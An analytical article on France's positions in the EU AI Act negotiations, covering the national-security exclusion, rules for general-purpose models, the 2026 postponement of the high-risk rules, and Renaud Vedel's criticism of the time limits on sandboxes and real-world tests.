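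Much less is legible on the articles themselves. Under the military exclusion in Article 2, a passage is redacted between the Spanish and Swedish comments, where France's would be in the table's fixed order of countries. On Article 5, which contains the bans, the only legible French entries are two notes that French experts were still working on it, one next to the exception for terrorism and imminent threats and the other next to the safeguards for live identification. The Council of the EU also redacted passages near the rules on live identification in its companion table. It is therefore unknown whether France asked for the identity-check exception that it later proposed as chair.

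As chair of the Council of the EU, France kept the AI Act's exclusion for military and national security purposes but reopened the question of whether it should cover only AI developed or used "exclusively" for them. The Council's draft on policing put that word in brackets to mark it for discussion. If an intelligence service and an ordinary police force both bought the same facial recognition software, the word would probably keep the software under the law, because it also has a police use. Without the word, the supplier could argue that one sale to the intelligence service exempted the whole product. Sweden had warned that very few systems are developed only for security or defence, so keeping the word could leave the exclusion covering almost nothing.

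Civil-liberties groups object that such an exclusion lets governments decide when the law applies to them. An intelligence service could use live facial recognition at a demonstration without meeting the conditions that apply to the police. Some governments shared the concern. Portugal wanted the definition of law enforcement to name intelligence agencies so that the ban would cover them, and warned of loopholes if they were left out. Malta thought that even the military exclusion should be reconsidered, and that any exemption should require a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment.

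The governments that wanted the exclusion replied that the treaty leaves national security to them, so the EU should not regulate it through a law on AI. The argument has some force, but Sweden's own comments show its limits. Sweden cited recent Court of Justice rulings, including one in a case from France, in which the treaty article alone had not been enough to keep national security measures outside EU law. It concluded that the AI Act needed an explicit clause. The same rulings also support the critics, because they suggest that the EU could regulate at least some of the private companies that supply security services. How far the exclusion should go was therefore partly a political choice. Even with a broad exclusion, intelligence services would have to obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but not the AI Act's bans or its rules on testing and documentation.

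According to the Council of the EU's progress report, most governments welcomed the exclusion, but some still wanted a clearer idea of what "national security" meant. France listed this among the questions that needed further work.

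## Where did France's line stand when Vedel left, and how did he judge the result?

Vedel left the coordinator's post in the summer of 2022 to head the private office of Jean-Noël Barrot, the new minister for the digital transition and telecommunications. Barrot announced his appointment on 4 July, according to French Tech Journal's *France's Surprising New Digital Minister*. By 2 September, ActuIA had reported that the economy ministry wanted a successor to Vedel, so he moved between those dates.

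The head of a French minister's private office manages the minister's advisers and passes instructions to the civil service. Barrot had taken over Cédric O's portfolio, so the new job brought Vedel closer to the making of France's position in Brussels. But Barrot's public statements expressed government policy, and they don't show what Vedel thought.

### The open questions of mid-2022

Czechia took over the Council presidency on 1 July and inherited a complete first draft, along with the questions France had left open. The Council of the EU's progress report, written for a meeting of ministers on 3 June, listed these as the definition of AI, the high-risk list, enforcement, the meaning of "national security" and the Commission's power to amend the annexes.

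France had also listed the AI Act's overlap with other EU laws, including the GDPR, its counterpart for the police, and product safety rules. It had tried to align the Act with these laws but still saw a risk of duplicated duties and legal uncertainty. The details of the draft were further along than its scope. France had rewritten the duties of high-risk AI providers, but governments were still arguing about who those duties would apply to.

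The Parliament wasn't ready either. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had published their draft report on 20 April, and the other members hadn't yet settled their amendments.

### The general approach of December 2022

France got almost the opposite of what it had asked for on the definition of AI. In autumn 2021 it had wanted to remove logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, from the definition. According to the Council of the EU's press release of 6 December 2022, the governments kept these approaches alongside machine learning and dropped the third group, statistics and optimisation.

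France did better on the high-risk list. The general approach added a test to exclude listed systems that are unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. A system could be excluded if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision, which would probably cover a program that only spots duplicate job applications. France had asked for something like this in 2021 but left the question open as chair, and the governments settled it when Czechia was chair.

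Much of the rest of the French text survived.

| Subject | French drafts, spring 2022 | General approach, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Eased, for example on data quality and small firms' documentation | Kept, with the same two examples |
| Compliance assessment | Simplified | Kept |
| Tests in real conditions | Allowed in sandboxes and, under conditions, outside them | Kept |
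| Fines for small firms | Lower | Kept |
| AI Board | More autonomy and a larger role | Kept, with a permanent subgroup for outside interests |
| General-purpose AI | Most high-risk requirements apply directly | Certain requirements apply after a further Commission act |
| National security | Excluded, with the scope still in dispute | Excluded, together with defence and military purposes |

France had described the requirements for high-risk systems as "less strict or less burdensome". The Council's press release described them as "more technically feasible and less burdensome". Both gave the same examples, so the change was probably more in presentation than in substance.

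The eight-person firm in Nantes risked a fine of up to €30 million under the Commission's proposal. Under the law adopted in 2024, a small firm that breaches the high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is lower. For this firm, with sales of €1 million, the maximum is €30,000.

The biggest change to the French text concerned general-purpose AI. The general approach still gave suppliers duties, but these would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact, and adopt an implementing act on how the requirements should apply. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that Czechia had already put this in its earlier drafts.

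There was a reasonable case for waiting, because the requirements were written for products with one purpose. But the Nantes firm needs information from its speech recognition supplier, and it would have had to wait for the Commission.

On biometrics, Agence Europe described a ban on identification at a distance and without the person's participation. This fits France's distinction between scanning a crowd and checking a traveller at a passport gate. The 2024 law settled two points that France had left in brackets. It excludes AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, and it deals with identity checks in a recital instead of the article on bans.

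The governments also tightened parts of the Commission's proposal. They extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and expanded the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to cover those who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. Some public bodies that use high-risk systems would also have to register in the EU database.

### France and the large models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. The Parliament responded by adding duties for foundation models.

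Barrot, whose office Vedel was then running, objected to the Parliament's text shortly before the vote on it in June 2023. He called the text "excessive", according to AI Business' *France*, and said Europe urgently needed its own generative models to avoid depending on others for decades. He also complained that the law did not cover intellectual property, disinformation or privacy.

In November 2023 France went further and proposed, with Germany and Italy, that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI more than in the technology itself.

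This was very different from the presidency's text of May 2022, which contained binding duties for suppliers of general-purpose systems. But that text was a chair's compromise and this was a government's own demand, so the difference doesn't prove that France changed its mind. There was also some continuity, because the French draft applied only where a system might have a high-risk use.

One likely reason for the tougher line is Mistral AI, a French developer of large models founded in the spring of 2023. The French draft would probably have exempted Mistral at that stage, because it excluded small and medium-sized suppliers. But by late 2023 negotiators were discussing rules for the models themselves, and France could not rely on that exemption.

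Haziyev (2025), in *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, attributes the French position to a wish to build European champions and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The thesis contrasts France with a more cautious Germany that prioritized legal clarity and accountability. This contrast is plausible as an account of the two countries' traditions, but it fits the end of the negotiation less well, since Germany also signed the joint proposal.

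France got only part of what it wanted. The final law sets binding rules for all providers of general-purpose AI models, including Mistral. The rules are somewhat lighter for open-source models, and providers of the most capable models have further duties.

The law also deals with the Nantes firm's problem. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Small suppliers are not exempt, so the firm is better off in this respect than under the French draft. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

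When the Council adopted the law in May 2024, France welcomed it as the first building block of AI regulation worldwide. In its statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), France asked that the law be implemented in a way that helps European innovation. It wanted no duplicated paperwork, protection for business secrets when developers summarise their training data, and flexible criteria for classifying general-purpose models.

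In its statement in the same document, Austria objected that the exceptions for live facial recognition were too broad, and it wanted to ban the police from using remote identification on recorded footage as well. France raised no complaint about policing, which suggests that it could accept the result.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 France's digital minister told a conference in Berlin that France and Germany supported a one-year delay (MLex, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). On 19 November the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to delay the rules for uses including CV analysis until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025), four months longer than France had supported.

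Postponing the rules for companies goes beyond anything the French presidency reported in May 2022, when it extended deadlines only for governments.

The case for the delay was largely practical. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes a heavier burden than expected to late standards and slow national preparations. Without standards, the Nantes firm would have to decide for itself what "suitably accurate" means for a CV-ranking program. But with the delay, its applicants would have to wait longer for protection against a faulty program.

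The Parliament and the governments had to agree before August 2026, or the old date would have applied. The Parliament wanted to move product laws, including those for medical devices, toys and lifts, to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk rules do not apply directly. A Council of the EU note from April 2026 records no support for this among the governments. They were resisting a larger exemption three years after Barrot had called the Parliament's text excessive.

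The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, reports that the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, as of October 2026. The others were still in development.

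Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. This is mostly right for the Nantes firm. The French presidency would have exempted it from needing a quality management system, but the 2024 law only lets microenterprises meet parts of that requirement in a simpler way. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extend this relief to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies. The Nantes firm would keep the relief after hiring a tenth employee, but its main gain is the extra sixteen months.

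### Vedel's later views

Vedel spoke about AI rules under his own name again in 2024, when he appeared before France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly. CESE's *Renaud Vedel, Ex-Coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) quotes one sentence from him, in which he said that when a new technology such as AI is applied to products and services, it is important to consider its characteristics to limit the risks. That view is compatible with the AI Act, but also with much lighter rules.

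His 2025 essay is far more useful. It appeared in *L'intelligence artificielle*, a special issue of the review of Horizons, the party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe. It discusses how France and Europe can depend less on foreign technology, and regulation is only one part of it. Vedel also blames weak investment, a shortage of computing power, slow adoption and poor computer science teaching in schools.

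Vedel supports the core of the AI Act. He says there is consensus on the duties to mark AI-generated content and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. He considers it "pertinent" to regulate uses that pose a high risk to safety or a risk of discrimination, and he thinks the risk of discrimination is inherent in any statistical system. He accepts that regulating these uses requires oversight from data collection to everyday use.

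He worries about how the EU applies the law. He expects companies and authorities to need years to work out the methods, and he wants them to proceed gradually because Europe had no trial period with voluntary rules. He overstates the case when he adds that none of Europe's partners chose binding law and that even California's governor gave up on it. The governor vetoed a major AI safety bill in September 2024, but South Korea's parliament passed a binding AI law that December, and California adopted a narrower law on advanced models after Vedel's essay appeared.

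The essay also clarifies his 2020 remark about the GDPR's age. He writes that data is an economic asset that has to circulate, and that Europe cannot develop its own AI for health or education without personal data. He wants regulators to be quicker and more open to innovation while still respecting people's rights. On copyright, he wants more experimentation, without putting either authors or innovators first.

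Vedel doubts that the AI Act struck all the right balances at the first attempt, and says it will need to be adjusted and simplified. He writes that the end of the negotiation was rushed, and that the law focused on large models but missed recent interactive AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

Vedel's first complaint is fair. Negotiators reached their deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks, with European elections six months away. But he does not mention that France had helped to reopen the dispute over foundation models weeks earlier. His description of the law's focus fits the final weeks of negotiation better than it fits the text. The chapter on general-purpose models takes up six of 113 articles, and the law treats an AI agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, like any other recruitment tool.

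### Did the limit on testing fall from two years to six months?

Vedel's most specific criticism is of the restrictions on sandboxes and real-world tests, which he calls an emblematic missed opportunity. He writes that the law limits both to six months, down from two years in the initial version.

The six-month figure is correct only for tests outside a sandbox. Under Article 60 of the final law, such a test can last up to six months, but the provider can extend it to a maximum of one year if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. Sandboxes have no six-month limit. Article 58 ties the length of a firm's participation to the complexity and scale of its project, and the authority can extend it.

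The two-year figure is harder to confirm. It can't come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which allowed sandboxes for "a limited time" and had no rules for tests outside them. The French presidency added such rules in 2022. Vedel may be referring to one of its drafts, but neither the progress report nor the press release on the general approach gives a duration.

He objects to the limit because biological, climatic and business phenomena follow annual cycles. He argues that developers need data from at least two full cycles and that a shorter test is likely to cause bias.

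If an employer hires most of its graduates in the autumn, a six-month trial starting in January would miss them. With the extension, the trial would include one autumn, but the developer still couldn't tell whether a fault was a one-off or would return every year.

That doesn't mean every test should last two years. A developer can also study past applications, and must keep monitoring the program after selling it. During a longer trial, an unproven program could affect many more applicants, although the law generally requires their informed consent. The climate example is even weaker, because Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. A program that forecasts crop yields would not normally be high-risk, so its developer could test it without a time limit.

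The 2026 amendments did not change the six-month limit. They let makers of more kinds of products, such as medical devices and toys, run tests outside sandboxes under Article 60. A new Article 60a lets governments permit similar tests for products such as cars and aircraft, with the same limit and possible extension.
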